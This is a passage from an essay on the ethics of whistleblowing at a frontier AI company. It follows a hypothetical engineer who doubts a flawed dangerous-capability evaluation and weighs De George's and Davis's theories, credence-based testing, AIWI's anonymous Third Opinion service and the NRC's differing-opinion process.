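2. the engineer has told their superiors;
3. the superiors have done nothing satisfactory, and the engineer has tried every channel in the company, including the board.

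An engineer is obliged to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. the engineer has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that their view is right;
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

Ruth doesn't yet meet the conditions for permission, because she hasn't tried the internal channels. Even if she had, the first condition would fit her case poorly, since it concerns harm that the product *will* do, and she thinks the release will probably do none. De George was writing about defects in products such as cars, where an engineer may be able to show that some customers will die. For a catastrophic risk, it makes more sense to read the condition as covering a serious chance of very great harm.

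The fourth condition is stricter than the test American federal courts use, which requires only that a disinterested observer *could* reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. Anyone who read Ruth's logs would accept that the tool crashed, but an impartial observer would also listen to Hanna and so wouldn't be convinced that the model is dangerous. As long as competent experts disagree, few employees will meet the fourth condition for a claim about catastrophe, although many could meet it for a claim that a company ignored its own safety policy.

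Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that theories of this kind don't fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. Whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up, but people normally have a duty to prevent harm to strangers only if it requires a modest sacrifice. Many whistleblowers expose fraud or deceit that threatens nobody's life. They also rarely prevent the harm, so the fifth condition would excuse nearly all of them. Roger Boisjoly, for example, gave evidence about *Challenger* only after the crew had died.

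Davis instead bases the duty on complicity, arguing that people should speak out when their own work would otherwise make them part of a serious wrong. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* describes this type of justification as concerned with how guilt is distributed, whereas the rival view justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. Ruth maintains the software that produced the misleading score, so she has a special reason to correct it, even if she can't stop the release.

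But complicity requires wrongdoing. If the manager knows about the crashes and the leaked answers and releases the model in good faith, she may be making a terrible mistake without doing anything wrong. Ruth would also need good reason to believe that the manager is acting wrongly, and her logs don't provide one. If the manager hides the crashes from the board, Ruth may have a duty to speak on Davis's account, no matter how likely a catastrophe is.

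### Testing the belief first

Before she takes a drastic step, Ruth can write down what would change her mind. Daniel is about to rerun the six crashed tasks, and the score will reach the threshold of 24 if the model solves at least two of them. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and that it would raise her credence in the dangerous capability from 0.4 to 0.65. For her credences to be consistent, the other result must lower it to 0.15, because her present credence should equal the average of the two:

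0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.4.

If a successful rerun would make her more worried but a failed one wouldn't reassure her at all, she has made a mistake. Either she is treating the rerun as stronger evidence than it is, or her worry doesn't depend on the crashes. Writing the figures down beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result.

Whatever the rerun shows, her credence will be above the thresholds for reporting internally and for telling a regulator, so she has no reason to delay an internal report. Going public can wait for the rerun, because only a bad result would take her credence above the 60% threshold for that step.

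Ruth should also look for the best case against her view. She could explain Hanna's argument in her own words and ask Hanna to correct it until Hanna is satisfied. Then she could ask what Hanna would expect to see if the argument were wrong. If Hanna says that a model relying on memorised answers would fail on newly written questions, they have found a test they both accept. Hanna is a better person to ask than a friend playing devil's advocate, because she actually holds the opposing view and knows which objections she finds convincing.

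### Third Opinion

Sometimes nobody inside the company is both expert and independent. AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a service that lets employees of frontier AI companies put questions to outside experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. It works as follows:

1. The employee submits a question through the Tor network, which hides where a message comes from.
2. AIWI helps to refine the question and choose independent experts.
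3. The experts agree to keep the question confidential before they see it.
4. AIWI passes their answers back and relays any further questions.
5. The employee decides what to do next, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In AIWI's worked example, an employee called Tom notices that his company doesn't publish its evaluations and asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask the more useful question of which considerations should decide the matter and what other leading companies have done. Ruth could likewise ask how worrying it would be if a model passed about half of a set of biology tasks, and how much her level of worry should change if published papers contained some of the answers.

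The service can't replace an investigation. AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and to make sure the colleague couldn't identify its source. So Ruth would have to leave out the exact score, the number of crashes and the tasks themselves, the details the experts would most like to know. Their answers would concern a case similar to hers, and she would have to judge how similar it is. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right.

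The service may also be too slow for Ruth, who has nine days. Tom's answers took three weeks to gather, though AIWI offers to try to work faster when necessary. The service is better suited to a concern that has been growing for months, such as a company's habit of counting crashes as failures.

### A formal process for dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, has a formal process for employees who think it has made a technical mistake. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps for submitting what it calls a differing professional opinion:

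1. The employee normally discusses the matter with managers first.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a form that describes the NRC's position, the employee's own view, its importance for safety and the likely consequences of ignoring it.
3. A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the dispute informally.
4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. One member comes from a list that the employee may supply, and the chair can't be the employee's boss or the boss's boss.
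5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates and writes a report.
6. A senior official makes a decision and gives reasons.
7. The employee can appeal.

The directive requires the panel to disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. This rule makes sense for people who can examine the evidence themselves, but outsiders who can't may still need to consider a dissenter's interests. Agreeing on a summary at the start also prevents the panel from refuting an argument the employee never made.

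The process has been too slow. The 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days, or about six months, and allowed another 77 for an appeal. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff formally objected. If a review of such an objection took six months, the 62 days would be over long before it ended.

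In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff will first rank each case by its importance for safety, and reviewers will set aside their other work. A separate process, non-concurrence, covers decisions that are still in draft, and two trial runs of its new version averaged 7.5 business days. That process would suit Ruth better, because her company hasn't yet approved the release, but it would still be slightly too slow for her. Faster reviews also carry a risk, because when the dispute is about how dangerous something is, whoever ranks it for safety has to take a side before the review begins.

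There is little good data on the results of the two processes. Nuclear News reports that staff use them about ten times a year or less, while the NRC makes thousands of decisions. Harrison's (2018) internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 concerns about the processes. The NRC's tracking data confirmed that cases took too long but could not confirm or refute the other concerns. Harrison also warned against judging the processes by the number of cases, which can rise because staff trust them more or because managers have stopped listening informally. The review doesn't report how often a dissent changed a decision.

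Dissenters sometimes win at least part of their case. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), about an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant, upheld an employee's criticism of an inspection report. The panel could not understand why the NRC had accepted the plant's review of how far the problem extended.

The evidence on how dissenters fare is worrying. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of people who had used the agency's non-concurrence process. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey of people who had submitted differing professional opinions, every respondent felt excluded from work and passed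 over for advancement.

These percentages are uncertain, because the NRC described the group it surveyed as very small, and people who lost their argument may be quicker to blame a poor review on retaliation. But potential dissenters will hear the same stories from colleagues and will consider the risk of retaliation when deciding whether to speak up. As Harrison observed, a dissent that would change a decision helps only if the employee submits it.
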